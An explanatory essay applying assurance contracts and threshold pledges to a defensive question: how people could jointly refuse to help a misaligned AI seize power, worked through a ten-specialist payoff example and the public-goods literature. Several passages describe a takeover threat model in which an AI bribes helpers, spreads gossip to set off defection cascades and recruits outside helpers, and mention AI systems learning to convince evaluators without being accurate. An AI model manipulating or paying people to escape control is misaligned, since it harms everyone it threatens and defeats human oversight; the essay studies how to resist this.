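# Assurance contracts and threshold pledges as a defence against defection to a misaligned AI

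## Why might people help an AI they expect to win, and what could a conditional pledge change?

An assurance contract is a promise that takes effect only if enough other people make it too. For example, households in a village might sign up to fund a new well on the condition that nobody pays unless fifty households sign. When people promise to take or refuse an action instead of giving money, the contract is called a threshold pledge. It takes effect if at least K of the N people who are given the chance to sign do so, and K is called the threshold.

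Economists have mostly studied assurance contracts as a way to pay for things that everyone can use, but they might also help people refuse something together. Suppose a dangerous AI system needs human help to take power, and the people it approaches would all prefer it to fail. Each may still help it because the others probably will. A pledge that binds nobody until enough people have signed is a partial remedy.

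### An AI that still needs people

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey written largely for policymakers, describes two ordinary ways this happens. Developers can reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, without making the answers more accurate. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

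Neither case is sinister, but the same sort of fault would be worrying in a system capable enough to get around the people who would correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether today's faults would develop into that, because there is too little evidence. Such faults have already occurred outside the laboratory. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which is about companies handing their AI research over to AI, misaligned agents have tried to hack government websites and outside firms.

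*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that until robots are as dexterous and as common as people, a rogue AI would have to rely on humans for physical work and on human industry for energy and hardware. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND reached a similar view, though he and two colleagues started from the sceptical hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he reports that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, and that an AI attempting it would have to persuade humans to help and later manage without them. Human help therefore matters most early on, so people would have to refuse it then.

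The website RentAHuman, through which AI agents hire people for physical tasks, makes it plausible that an AI with money could find people to do its errands. In February 2026, Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for paid manual labor tasks* counted more than 11,000 job ads there, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* said the platform was probably a gimmick. RentAHuman now claims more than 787,000 profiles. Someone hired to count pigeons is not defecting, because defection means knowingly helping the AI against the other people it threatens, for reward or for safety.

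People should have some leverage over an AI that needs them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a bargaining model to work out how much. In the model, an AI that does not care about people will give them at most the fraction of its output that their cooperation adds, so their leverage shrinks as the AI becomes able to do without them. Mohseni also finds that if the AI can buy the same input from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have got with no deal, however badly the AI needs the input. The exception is a supplier whom nobody can undercut, such as a coalition that controls the input jointly. A threshold pledge tries to form such a coalition from people who have no control over one another.

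Why would someone who dreads the AI's victory help to bring it about? Greed explains some of it. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) suggests that a small fraction of people at AI companies might compromise security for extreme personal gain in a deal with the system, and adds that an AI might come across compromising information about an employee. (This is an argument about what could happen; nobody has measured the fraction.)

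The more troubling reason is that a person may think the AI is going to win, even if she is not greedy and has no guilty secret. She would then expect her refusal to save nobody and only make the winner her enemy. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), humanity fights a world war over whether to accept rule by AI systems. The side that accepts it wins with the systems' help, and the survivors live pleasantly until the systems no longer need anyone and begin using the survivors as raw material. The story is not a forecast, but it raises the question of how much people would gain by joining the winning side.

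More optimistically, the economist Henry Thompson thinks that even a misaligned superintelligence would often gain more by trading with people than by robbing them (*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). In his bleakest case, the AI has no long-term stake in humanity, but it cannot steal what people have not yet produced, so it has to pay them in advance. Thompson also assumes that no third party could enforce a contract against such a powerful system. A specialist who took both points seriously would want to be paid before doing any work, rather than rely on a reward after the AI's victory.

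### Ten specialists

From here on, the argument uses one invented example. Its numbers are illustrative and stand for whatever people care about, not only money.

Suppose a misaligned AI makes a bid for control and asks ten specialists to help. If at least seven refuse, the bid fails. Each of the ten gains 100 if the bid fails and 0 if it succeeds. The AI pays each helper 20 in advance, which the helper keeps either way. Anyone who refused loses 30 if the bid succeeds, because the AI punishes refusers or shuts them out.

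Each of the ten ends up with 100 if they all refuse and 20 if they all help, so they face no dilemma as a group. The dilemma arises when one of them decides what to do given what the other nine do.

| How many of the other nine refuse | She refuses | She helps | Her better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven or more | 100 | 120 | Help |
| Exactly six | 100 | 20 | Refuse |
| Five or fewer | −30 | 20 | Help |

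When seven or more of the others refuse, the bid fails whatever she does, so she may as well have the 20 on top of the 100. This is free riding, which means leaving the sacrifice to others because they will reach the goal without one's contribution.

When exactly six others refuse, she is pivotal, meaning that her choice decides whether the AI wins. A seventh refusal would stop it. This is the only row of the table in which she does better by refusing, getting 100 instead of 20.

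If five or fewer others refuse, the AI's bid succeeds even if she refuses too, and she loses 30 by refusing but gains 20 by helping. She would gladly refuse if enough others did, but she doesn't because she fears that too few will join her. Economists call this the assurance problem.

Free riding and the assurance problem look alike from outside, since both end with someone taking the AI's money. The economist Alexander Tabarrok (1998) separates them in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, using the example of a town that can prevent a flood only by raising a dike to six feet. A resident who builds while the others stay home loses 100. If the others build, he gets 900 by helping and 950 by staying home. Tabarrok then supposes that everyone in the town would be ashamed to free ride, but nobody knows this about the others. Each resident will now help if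 he expects the others to, but will stay home if he doesn't, because nobody wants to work on a dike that cannot hold. The town can therefore flood even though everyone in it would have helped if they had expected the others to.

Fear and free riding can be separated in the same way in the example of the ten specialists. If the AI pays nothing, there is no gain from free riding, since helping and refusing both bring 100 when seven others refuse. The fear remains, because when five or fewer others refuse, helping still brings 0 and refusing brings −30. Now suppose the AI does pay, but after winning treats its helpers as badly as everyone else, as in the story of the world war. A helper then ends with −10 (the payment of 20 minus 30), and a refuser still ends with −30. So warning people that the AI will betray its helpers, even if they believe it, does not by itself give a lone refuser a reason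 to hold out. Appealing to her conscience doesn't either, if a lack of conscience was never the problem.

### How a refusal comes apart

Suppose that all ten begin by refusing. Each can see that the other nine are refusing too, and that the group has three more refusals than it needs. Three people then take the money. Real people are often better than this, and some would refuse on principle, but the payoffs favour taking it. That leaves exactly seven, and the group needs every one of them. If each of the seven is sure that the other six will refuse, all seven keep refusing.

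Then a rumour spreads that one of them is going to leave. Each of the other six now expects only five others to refuse, which puts them in the bottom row of the table, where holding out is worth −30 and helping is worth 20. All six therefore do better by helping. Nobody likes the AI any more than before, and the rumour need not be true, since expecting a defection is enough to change which choice looks better. This is a defection cascade, in which each defection makes the AI look more likely to win and so prompts the next. It leaves all ten on the losing side of a contest they had been winning.

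Refusing can be the better bet even if the seven have some doubt about each other, but only a little. Suppose one of them thinks each of the other six will hold with probability *q*, independently of the rest. Refusing brings her 100 if all six hold and −30 otherwise, while helping brings a sure 20. Refusing is the better bet only if *q*⁶ is above 50/130, or about 0.38, which means *q* must be a little over 0.85. Refusing is still slightly better if each colleague has a one-in-seven chance of leaving, but at one in six she should help the AI, because the probability that all six hold is then only about a third. An AI that was good at persuasion might therefore get her help by spreading a little gossip about her colleagues, without winning anyone over to its cause.

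Unlike the specialists in the example, real people differ from one another. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled these differences in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person has a personal threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. (K, by contrast, is a term of the pledge.) Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, with personal thresholds for rioting of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window, which sets off the person at 1, and the two of them set off the person at 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person at 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the person at 0 would still break the window, but nobody would follow. In general, if *r*(*t*) is the share of the crowd that has joined by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose personal threshold is *x* or lower, then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)). The process stops when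 nobody new joins, at a share *r* for which *F*(*r*) = *r*.

Suppose each of the ten specialists will help the AI once a certain number of the others have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 9. All ten then defect. If the specialist with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one would defect, and the other nine would hold out and defeat the AI. Yet the two groups would give almost the same answers to a questionnaire about how much they hated the idea of helping. Granovetter's model suits the fear in the example better than the greed, because his rioters join when many others already have, whereas a free rider takes the money because the refusers are strong.

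Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give refusers a reason not to rely on a lucky gap in the chain to stop a cascade. They reran the model with simulated people who occasionally act against their personal thresholds and can also reverse their decisions. With errors averaging about 3 per cent, most of the sensitivity to one missing person disappeared. Chance behaviour could also start a cascade in a group where nobody had been willing to go first. If these results from simulated crowds carry over to real ones, somebody will sooner or later act despite the gap, and the outcome will depend on how ready the others are to follow.

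### What a conditional pledge changes

In the flood story, the mayor's remedy is to call everyone willing to build to the town hall and begin work only if enough people come to raise the dike to six feet in time. This changes only one outcome in Tabarrok's payoff table. A person who volunteers when the others do not now gets 0 instead of losing 100.

The specialists could do the same with a pledge to refuse that takes effect once seven of the ten have signed. If only six sign, the pledge lapses. The six can then take the AI's 20 if the offer is still open, and none of them has lost 30 by holding out alone. If seven sign and keep their word, the bid fails and each of them has 100. Signing is therefore much less risky than a plain refusal. In a cascade, people move one after another, and each tries to judge from the last departure what the next person will do. A pledge removes this guessing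 because it collects all the answers before any of them takes effect.

A conditional pledge does less to prevent free riding. Once seven others have signed, an eighth specialist still does better by staying out and collecting 120. The mayor in Tabarrok's example has the same problem, so he tries a stricter rule, under which the dike goes ahead only if everyone in town agrees to help. Nobody can then free ride, but a single hold-out can stop the project. If people expect a hold-out, they have no reason to agree, so whether a threshold makes signing rational depends partly on what the signers believe about each other.

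A conditional pledge first needs specialists who are willing to sign it. A free rider would prefer that others sign, and a cautious person may not want the AI to find her name on a list. The pledge must then reach its threshold to take effect. If it needs seven signatures and gets only six, it stops nothing, however sincere the six signers are.

The last task is to keep the pledge. The villagers funding a well can put their money in an account until the fiftieth household has signed, so they don't have to trust each other to pay. A refusal to help an AI can't be deposited in advance. Each signer has to refuse when the AI makes its offer, and again when it makes a better one, and signing doesn't by itself change her payoffs. With exactly seven signers, a one-in-six doubt about each of the others is again enough to make helping the better bet, unless she faces a penalty for breaking the pledge.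 A court or an employer could normally impose one, but if the AI wins, they may have no power left to punish anyone. The pledge has to bind people who expect the AI to win, and they will discount the penalty accordingly. A bond, which a signer deposits beforehand and loses if she breaks her word, might solve this, provided that whoever holds the money can find out about the breach and act on it while the outcome is still open.

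## When does an all-or-nothing threshold make signing rational?

Suppose for now that everyone who signs a pledge keeps their word. Whether a person should sign then depends mostly on how likely the pledge is to fall exactly one signature short without theirs. If far too few others will sign, their signature achieves nothing but does them no harm. If plenty of others will sign, they get the benefit anyway. So a threshold makes signing rational for people who expect to be needed, and its height affects how many people expect that.

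### The mayor's two rules

In the flood story, Tabarrok compares three versions of the game. The table shows what one resident ends up with in each.

| Rule | Others stay home, he helps | Others stay home, he stays home | Others help, he helps | Others help, he stays home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −100 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| Work starts only if enough people come | 0 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| Work starts only if everyone agrees | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

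Requiring a minimum number of people to come prevents wasted effort, but people are still tempted to free ride. Tabarrok concludes that if the residents care only about these payoffs, they all stay home and the plain floods.

If the mayor requires everyone to agree, that temptation disappears and everyone agreeing becomes a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. A game can have several equilibria, and an equilibrium needn't be good for anyone. Everyone staying home is also an equilibrium here, because a resident who turns up alone still gets no dike.

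Tabarrok is slightly too pessimistic about the milder rule. His tables cover the cases where the others build the dike and where they don't, but omit the case where they are exactly one person short. McBride (2004), in *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*, covers all three cases, calling them "lost cause", "pivotal" and "redundant". In the pivotal case, a resident who helps gets 900 instead of 0. The milder rule therefore has equilibria in which exactly enough people build the dike, each knowing that it wouldn't be built without him.

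### Why "nobody signs" survives

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, worked out the equilibria for games in which each person either makes a fixed contribution or doesn't, and everyone gets the good if enough people contribute. Dufwenberg and Patel (2015), in *Reciprocity Networks and the Participation Problem*, restate the game: the good is worth 1 to each person, joining lowers a person's payoff by *x* (between 0 and 1), and the group needs *w* participants, which is more than one but fewer than everyone.

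Without refunds, and if nobody chooses at random, either exactly *w* people join or nobody does. If more than *w* joined, any one of them could drop out and still get the good. If some joined but fewer than *w*, they would contribute and get nothing.

A lapsed pledge works like a refund because its signers owe nothing. It is still an equilibrium for exactly *w* people to join. But someone who joins a failing effort now loses nothing and has no reason to leave, so any group at least two short of *w* is an equilibrium too. If the group is only one short, an outsider gains 1 − *x* by joining. Refunds therefore keep all the old equilibria and add new ones in which the effort fails. When everyone must agree, Tabarrok counts over 33 million equilibria for a group of 25, and the group gets the good in only one of them. His count wrongly includes the 25 cases with a single hold-out, who would gain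 by joining, but removing them hardly changes the total.

"Nobody signs" is an equilibrium because one signature changes nothing when nobody else signs. It is weak when signing has no downside, because a signature might still help if the signer is wrong about the others. Even a small downside strengthens it. Tabarrok points out that walking to the town hall takes some effort, and a resident who expects to be alone there will stay home. For one of the ten specialists, the downside might be that the AI finds her name on the list.

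Bagnoli and Lipman are more hopeful in *Provision of Public Goods* (1989). They studied what economists now call the provision point mechanism, in which people choose how much money to give and get it back if the total falls short of a fixed sum. Suppose a streetlight costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two neighbours. Both giving nothing is an equilibrium, since neither would pay the whole cost alone.

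Bagnoli and Lipman argue that sensible neighbours would not leave the light unbuilt. Neither should ever offer more than 0.6, because a smaller offer is never worse and is sometimes better. If each can count on the other to follow this rule, an offer below 0.4 can't complete the funding, and a larger one is safe because the money is returned if the funding falls short. Bagnoli and Lipman keep only the equilibria that pass this test and also survive small mistakes by the other players. Whenever the light is worth more to the group than it costs, the group builds it in every remaining equilibrium, with contributions that add up to exactly the cost.

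The result depends on those extra tests of what is sensible. Li, Liu and Swallow (2014), in *Assurance Payments for Multi-Unit Public Goods Provision*, stress that without them the threshold alone can't rule out the equilibrium in which everyone free rides. Bagnoli and Lipman also assume that everyone knows exactly what the light is worth to everyone else. They admit this is very strong, although their result for a single light still holds with a little uncertainty. The assumption is hard to justify for ten specialists whom an AI is approaching in private. A specialist also can't partly refuse, so Palfrey and Rosenthal's yes-or-no game fits her better.

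### Choosing K for the ten specialists

Suppose the specialists' pledge takes effect only if at least K = 7 of them sign. Those who don't sign help the AI. If the pledge lapses, the AI's offer is still open and everyone takes it.

| How many of the other nine sign | She signs | She stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Seven or more | 100 | 120 |
| Exactly six | 100 | 20 |
| Five or fewer | 20 | 20 |

A signer no longer risks the loss of 30 that a lone refuser faced. Signing gains her 80 if exactly six others sign and loses her 20 if seven or more do. Signing is therefore the better choice if the chance that exactly six others sign, given that at least six do, is above one in five.

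If she thinks each of the other nine will sign with the same probability, independently, signing is better as long as that probability is below about 0.80. Above that, she is confident enough in her colleagues that she would rather leave it to them. Without a pledge, refusing is never the better choice on beliefs of this kind, although at a probability of about 0.72 it comes within a point or so. So the pledge can bring in even entirely selfish people. If all ten sign with a probability of about 0.80, none of them can do better by choosing differently, and the pledge reaches seven signatures about 87 per cent of the time.

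Leaving the choice to sign partly to chance works only in small groups. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that equilibria in which people do this "disappear" as the group grows. Take a pledge among 1,000 people with K = 700 and the same payoffs. Signing is better only if each of the others signs with a probability below about 0.65, and at that probability the pledge would succeed less than 1% of the time. A large group would need another way to decide which 700 people sign.

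Even ten specialists have some trouble settling which seven should refuse, since there are 120 possible groups of seven and each specialist would like to be in none of them. Dufwenberg and Patel find that a wish to repay kindness doesn't single out one group by itself, but sometimes can when extra participants lighten the load for the rest. Eight volunteers can share the work of seven, but refusing is harder to share because an eighth refuser gives up her own 20 and the other seven are no better off.

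If K = 10, all ten specialists must sign, so there is no question of who should. If the other nine have all signed, a specialist gets 100 by signing and 20 by staying out. Otherwise, she gets 20 either way. She is never worse off for signing, but the pledge fails if even one specialist doesn't sign, whether out of stubbornness or fear or because she is away. If each specialist independently signs with probability 0.95, all ten sign only about 60 per cent of the time, whereas at least seven sign about 99.9 per cent of the time.

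That comparison makes K = 7 look better than it is, because selfish people who expected 95 per cent of their colleagues to sign would not sign themselves. The next table shows both sides of the trade-off.

| K | She gains by signing if each of the others signs with a probability below | Chance the pledge takes effect if each signs with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.80 | 99.9% |
| 8 | 0.89 | 98.8% |
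| 9 | 0.97 | 91% |
| 10 | 1 | 60% |

In this example, K = 9 looks like a good compromise. It allows one person to drop out, and a selfish specialist still does better by signing when the others are 95 per cent likely to. If most of the ten would sign out of duty, K = 7 is safer because the threshold can still be met if three people don't sign.

Governments face a similar choice when they decide how many countries must ratify a treaty before it binds any of them. *Creating a good atmosphere* (de Meza, Black and Levi, 1993) analysed this choice for an agreement on greenhouse gases and found that the best ratification level was fairly robust to changes in circumstances. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who has to choose K without knowing the exact payoffs, although countries negotiating over emissions are in a very different position from specialists who have received an offer from an AI.

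Setting K above the seven refusals that would stop the AI makes people feel needed only if they believe there will be no second attempt, perhaps because the AI's offer is about to expire. Suppose K = 9 and only eight people sign. The pledge lapses, although eight refusals would have been enough. The eight then have good reason to draw up a new pledge with K = 8, and a hold-out who expects this will not sign the original.

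### A running tally

So far each specialist has had to guess how many others will sign. Organisers could publish a running tally instead.

Suppose they approach the ten one at a time with K = 7, and each can see the tally but gets only one chance to sign. The last person signs if the tally is six. Reasoning backwards from there, each specialist signs only if everyone left must sign to reach seven. Otherwise she stays out, knowing that those after her will have to make up the number. The first three therefore stay out and the last seven sign. If everyone reasons this way, "nobody signs" is no longer an equilibrium, but the outcome is rather unfair, and it fails if any of the last seven reasons differently.

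Petitions usually let people sign at any time before a deadline. A selfish specialist would wait, hoping to be one of the three who aren't needed. If everyone waits until the last few minutes, they have no time to react to the tally and must again guess what the others will do. With K = 10, she gains nothing by waiting, because the pledge can't take effect without her.

The tally is more useful to a frightened specialist. Suppose signing imposes a burden of 1 on her, whether in time or in exposure to the AI. If she can't see whether others have signed, she should sign only if she thinks each of them will do so with a probability above about 0.27. If the burden is 5, that probability rises to about 0.39. Once she can see five signatures, she has much less to fear, so early signatures make it easier for others to sign. But a tally can also stall. If it still stands at two after a week, people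 who would have signed may decide that the pledge will fail, and it then fails because they don't sign. Organisers could avoid this by collecting the early signatures privately and publishing the tally only once it reached, say, four.

Signatures also tend to stop at K. Once seven people have signed, the remaining three have no selfish reason to add their names, so the pledge takes effect with no spare signatures. This is harmless only if every signer keeps her word, because a single defection leaves fewer than K.

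### When the pledge's number is wrong

The specialists know that seven refusals will stop the AI. Real signers would probably have to estimate this number, and they could get it wrong. If K is too high, the pledge may lapse even when it has enough signers to stop the AI. If K is too low, the signers may refuse and take losses without stopping the AI. Suppose stopping the AI takes eight refusals, and exactly seven people sign a pledge with K = 7. The pledge takes effect and all seven refuse, but the AI still wins and each of them loses 30.

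The pledge was meant to prevent that loss, so doubt about how many refusals are enough brings back some of the fear. Suppose a specialist expects exactly six others to sign. Signing gets her 100 if seven refusals are enough and −30 if they aren't, while staying out gets her 20. She should sign only if she thinks the chance that seven are enough is above 50/130, or about 38 per cent.

Uncertainty about the number needed can also encourage people to join. McBride compares it to coup plotters not knowing how large their faction has to be. In his model there are no refunds, and people join if their chance of being pivotal is greater than the cost of joining divided by the value of success. If everyone knows that an effort needs five people, five people joining is an equilibrium. If it instead needs four, five or six, each equally likely, and six join, each has a one-in-three chance of being pivotal.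 Six will therefore join if the cost is less than a third of the value, and otherwise nobody will. Uncertainty thus tends to increase participation when success is worth a lot compared with the cost of joining, and to reduce it otherwise.

McBride's laboratory experiment supported this only moderately. Subjects contributed more when they thought they were more likely to be pivotal, but they didn't follow the model's rule closely. Nitzan and Romano (1990), in *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*, found that when people don't know the cost in advance, often every equilibrium supplies too little of the good. Some kinds of uncertainty have this effect even in tiny amounts.

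There may also be no sharp threshold, because each refusal might only slow the AI down a little. *Binary participation and incremental provision of public goods* (Gradstein and Nitzan, 1990) studies groups in which each extra participant adds something, but less than the one before, and treats this as a many-person prisoner's dilemma. An example from Bagnoli and Lipman shows why a gradual effect makes free riding easier. Two people each value one streetlight at 1 and a second at another 0.7. One light costs 1 and two cost 2.3, so both lights are worth having. But at least one of the two people must be paying 1 or more. If she cuts her payment by 1, she loses only the second light, which is worth 0.7 to her. Bagnoli and Lipman's remedy is to raise the money in rounds, so that falling short in any round stops all further building. A pledge could create a similar threshold by releasing everyone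 if fewer than K sign, but the signers would then be threatening to abandon a refusal that was doing some good.

An AI might also be able to raise the number of refusals needed to stop it. If seven of ten specialists must refuse, the AI needs four helpers. Each helper it finds outside the group raises the number of refusals needed by one. If it finds three, all ten specialists have to refuse, and a pledge with K = 7 could commit seven people to refusals that can't stop the AI on their own. If it finds four, no pledge among the ten can stop it.

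## What changes when signers are paid if the pledge fails?

An ordinary pledge gives a specialist no reason to sign if she expects it to fail. Tabarrok proposes paying the signers if the contract fails. He calls this a dominant assurance contract because, on the right terms, signing is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever anyone else does.

### The terms of the contract

In Tabarrok's model, an organiser offers N people the same contract. If fewer than a threshold of K people sign, the organiser pays each signer a failure payment F. If K or more sign, each signer pays the organiser a price S, and the organiser spends C on something worth V to each of the N people, whether or not they signed. In the table, X is the number who sign.

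| | Fewer than K sign | K or more sign |
|---|---|---|
| A signer gets | F | V − S |
| A non-signer gets | 0 | V |
| The organiser gets | −XF | XS − C |

Suppose K = N, so everyone has to sign, and S is less than V. If all the others sign, a person gets V − S by signing and 0 by staying out, because the contract fails without her. If anyone else stays out, the contract fails whatever she does, and she gets F by signing and 0 by staying out. V − S and F are both above zero, so she does better by signing in either case. The same is true for everyone else, so they all sign.

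Tabarrok gives an example in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better*. Ten people would each get $100 of value from something that costs $800. Each pays $80 if all ten sign, and each signer gets $5 if fewer do. A person who signs therefore gains $20 if the other nine also sign and $5 if any of them doesn't.

F can be very small, as long as it exceeds the trouble of signing. If everyone reasons this way, the organiser never has to pay it. Tabarrok compares it to a promise to repay depositors in full if there is a run on a bank, which can prevent the run and so cost nothing. The organiser can also set S just below V and keep almost the whole surplus, VN − C, so the contract is worth offering whenever the group values the good at more than it costs. Tabarrok expects competition between organisers to push S down to C/N, or $80 in his example.

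### When not everyone has to sign

If K is below N, the failure payment still rules out a shortfall. When fewer than K people sign, any non-signer would do better to sign, because she would get F or, if hers is the last signature needed, V − S. When more than K sign, any signer could drop out, save S and still enjoy the good. So if nobody chooses at random, exactly K people sign. No signer wants to leave, because the contract would then fail, and no non-signer wants to join, because she already gets V without giving up S.

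The group now gets the good in every one of these equilibria, which is a big improvement on an ordinary assurance contract, but it still has to settle who the K people are. Tabarrok, Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas recently studied a similar problem, in which a buyer needs several owners to sell and those who hold out can earn more. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) explains that the failure payment removes the equilibria in which the deal fails, but the owners still face a volunteer's dilemma, in which some must come forward and each hopes that others will.

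The dilemma disappears if the organiser can keep non-signers from using the good. Tabarrok's example is a bridge that only signers may cross. A non-signer then gets 0 whether or not the contract succeeds, while a signer gets F if it fails and V − S if it succeeds, so signing is dominant at any K.

### The ten specialists again

The specialists pay no price S, but a signer gives up the AI's 20 when the pledge takes effect. With K = 10, she already had good reason to sign if the other nine did. If any of them doesn't, the pledge lapses, and she now ends up with 20 + F if she signed and 20 if she didn't. Any positive F therefore makes signing strictly better, as long as signing itself costs her less than F.

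The payment gives her a reason to sign even if she is sure that a colleague won't. But if the colleague won't sign on any terms, the pledge still lapses, and the nine others collect F.

With K = 7, the payoffs are as follows.

| How many of the other nine sign | She signs | She stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Seven or more | 100 | 120 |
| Exactly six | 100 | 20 |
| Five or fewer | 20 + F | 20 |

The failure payment F changes only the bottom row. A specialist who expects few others to sign now has a reason to sign, but one who expects plenty of signatures still does better by free riding. If all ten sign with the same probability, an F of 20, which is as much as the AI pays, raises the chance of reaching seven signatures only from about 87 to about 89 per cent. So in a small group, F is useful mainly because it removes the equilibrium in which nobody signs.

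The AI's defeat protects everyone, so free riders can't be excluded. A funder could instead promise signers a separate reward if the pledge takes effect. If the reward were worth more than 20, signing would be the best choice at any K. But all ten would then sign, and the funder would owe them more than 200 in total.

F also has to compensate signers for the risk that the AI identifies them, and reducing that risk may cost less than paying for it. Cashman (2026) proposes "social assurance contracts", which resemble an open letter that is published, with its signers' names, only once enough people have privately signed it. A specialist who trusted that her name would stay secret if the pledge failed would sign for a smaller F, although the organiser would have to pay it without leaving a trail that the AI could follow back to her.

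### When people's values are private

Tabarrok's proof assumes that the organiser knows what the good is worth to each person. But Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) quotes Paul Samuelson's 1954 warning that each person gains by pretending to be less interested in a shared good than they are.

Tabarrok therefore also analyses a version in which each person's V comes from a known distribution but only she knows her own. Let *p* be the chance that the contract succeeds if she signs, and *r* the chance that it succeeds if she doesn't. She should sign if

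(1 − *p*)F + *p*(V − S) ≥ *r*V.

The difference *p* − *r* is the chance that exactly K − 1 others sign, which is the chance that she is pivotal. So the rule becomes

V × (chance that she is pivotal) ≥ *p*S − (1 − *p*)F.

The right-hand side is her expected net payment, after subtracting any failure payment. People sign if the good is worth at least V\* to them, where V\* is the value at which the two sides are equal. Each signer's expected net payment is therefore V\* times her chance of being pivotal. An organiser who raises the price must also raise F to keep the same people signing, so he gains nothing from the higher price.

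The organiser's expected takings from all the signers are V\*K times the chance that exactly K people sign. In that case each signer, like a shopper, gets the good only if she pays, whereas if more than K sign, any one of them could have had it for free. Tabarrok concludes that all of the organiser's profit comes from the chance that every signer is pivotal.

He then works through a case in which values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the good costs nothing to produce. The most profitable threshold is about half the group, and V\* is about one half. Each person signs with probability of about one half, so the group gets the good about half the time. In a large group, F must roughly equal S.

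Hardly anyone in a large group is pivotal, so a person at the cutoff who signs is more or less betting that the contract will fail. She loses S if it succeeds and wins F if it fails, so the bet is fair when the chance of success is F/(F + S). *Assurance Contracts in Threshold Public Goods Provision with Incomplete Information* (An, Li and Liu, 2017) finds the same ratio for large groups in which everyone has to sign. If F equals S, the contract succeeds half the time, and if F is twice S, it succeeds two-thirds of the time.

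### Large groups raise little money

Tabarrok seems to make a slip when he writes that the organiser's expected profit in the evenly spread case is proportional to N/2. With V\* at one half and K at N/2, his own formula gives N/4 times the chance that exactly half the group signs. That chance shrinks as the group grows, roughly as √(2/(πN)), so the expected profit is only about 0.2√N.

| People asked | Chance that exactly half sign | Expected takings | Average value of the good to the whole group |
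|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 2 | 50 |
| 400 | 4% | 4 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 20 | 5,000 |

David Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand never could. Tabarrok disputes this in his Cato Unbound essay, using a contract that pays signers if the pledge fails. Hume's claim seems more plausible when only each person knows how much they value the project, because four times as many people then bring in only twice as much money.

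The problem is smaller in several circumstances, and small groups are one of them, since √N isn't so far below N. It also shrinks if the good is worth at least some minimum to everyone. If values are spread between 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, the organiser can require everyone to sign, charge just under 1 and collect almost N. Values that cluster together have a similar effect. Tabarrok considers 100 people whose values follow a bell curve around one half, with a standard deviation of 1/12. The organiser should then require all 100 signatures and set V\* at 0.243, which brings in about 22 out of a total value of 50. (Tabarrok puts the chance of success here at over 99 per cent. That seems to be the chance that any one person signs, and the chance that all 100 do is about 90 per cent.)

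Revenue that grows slowly can also be enough if the cost doesn't grow. In *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants*, Hellwig (2003) studied shared goods whose cost doesn't depend on how many people use them. He found that even if members of a group may hide how much they value such a good and refuse to take part, the amount the group can supply approaches the ideal amount as the group gets larger, provided that the ideal amount doesn't grow without limit.

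A refusal pledge isn't meant to raise money, so raising little doesn't directly matter. But its signers are also less likely to be pivotal in a large group, which is why the pledge among 1,000 people with K = 700 almost always failed. With a failure payment F of 20, each person is in effect betting 20 against 20, and the pledge succeeds about 56 per cent of the time. F therefore helps the group of 1,000 much more than it helped the group of ten.

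The scheme is expensive, however. For a 90 per cent chance of success, F would need to be about 175. The funder would then need about 122,000 to cover as many as 699 signers, which is more than the 100,000 that the AI's defeat is worth to the thousand people themselves.

### Sharing a fixed pot

A funder can limit what they pay by setting aside a fixed pot for the signers to share. *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses* (Zubrickas, 2014) applies this to fundraising in which people choose how much to give. If the total falls short, everyone gets their money back, plus a share of the pot proportional to what they offered. Someone who offered *x* out of a total of *T* gets a bonus of (*x*/*T*) × *B*, where *B* is the size of the pot.

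Suppose Bagnoli and Lipman's two neighbours, whose streetlight costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each, share a pot of money if their offers fall short. It is no longer an equilibrium for both to offer nothing, because either could offer a penny and take the whole pot. Other shortfalls aren't equilibria either, because a neighbour who offers a little more gets a larger share. If their offers come to more than 1, either can save money by offering less. In equilibrium, the total is therefore exactly 1, as long as the pot isn't too big.

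A pot larger than 0.2 is too big. A neighbour who pays *x* towards the light gains 0.6 − *x*. If she trims her offer slightly, the light goes unbuilt and she gets about *xB* from a pot of size *B*. With no pot, she would pay up to 0.6. With a pot of 0.1, she would pay at most about 0.55. With a pot of 0.2, she would pay at most 0.5, so the neighbours can only split the cost equally. With a larger pot, at least one neighbour would do better by offering slightly too little, however they split the cost.

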